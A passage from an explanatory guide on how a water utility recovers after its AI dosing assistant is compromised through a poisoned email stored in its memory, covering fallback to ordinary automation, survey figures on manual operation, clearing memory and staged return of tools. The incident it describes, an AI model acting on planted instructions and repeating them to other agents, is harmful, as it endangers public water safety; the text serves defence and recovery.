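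The utility then returns to ordinary automation or manual operation. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds in advance for when to do this. An ordinary controller can adjust the dose using readings from the independent sensor. It should start from the pump's current speed and move gradually to its own target so that the dose does not jump.

The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, writes that only 15% of respondents to a SANS survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the OT Cyber Coalition, a US industry group, cites the survey and calls for resilience to become a central aim of US AI security policy.

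Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, adds that SANS surveyed 696 industrial security professionals and that another 40% didn't know how long their sites could run by hand. Seven vendors, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks, sponsored the survey. The question was about cyberattacks in general. An attack through the dosing assistant may leave the PLCs and SCADA system unharmed, so the utility could probably rely on ordinary automation. It would need manual operation if it could no longer trust those systems either.

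### Clearing memory and reinstating tools

Before deleting anything, staff should copy the assistant's memory, settings and logs as evidence. They can then restore the memory from a copy made before the malicious text arrived. If they cannot tell when that was, starting with an empty memory is safer.

The assistant may also have repeated the poisoned text outside its memory, in a shift summary, a maintenance order or a message to another agent. Staff need to find and correct everything the assistant wrote after reading the text, and remove the original email from the mailbox. Otherwise the assistant could read the same instruction again when it returns to service.

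Tools should return one at a time:

1. Staff compare each tool's code and description with the approved versions, and replace any passwords or tokens that a suspect server could have read.
2. They repeat the attack that succeeded, along with new variations, in the simulator.
3. They run another 300 trials on every path that the repair affects.
4. The assistant returns with read-only access, and staff compare its recommendations with the doses that operators choose.
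5. The utility restores write access with tighter limits than before, and relaxes them only after a period without problems.

The utility should practise all of this before it has an incident. In Christopher's survey, only a third of organisations tested or simulated recovery of their industrial systems, and 31% had written plans for individual sites. Organisations that included frontline technicians in their exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report being well prepared. The organisations rated their own readiness, so this doesn't prove that the exercises worked, but technicians are still worth including because they would have to dose the water by hand.
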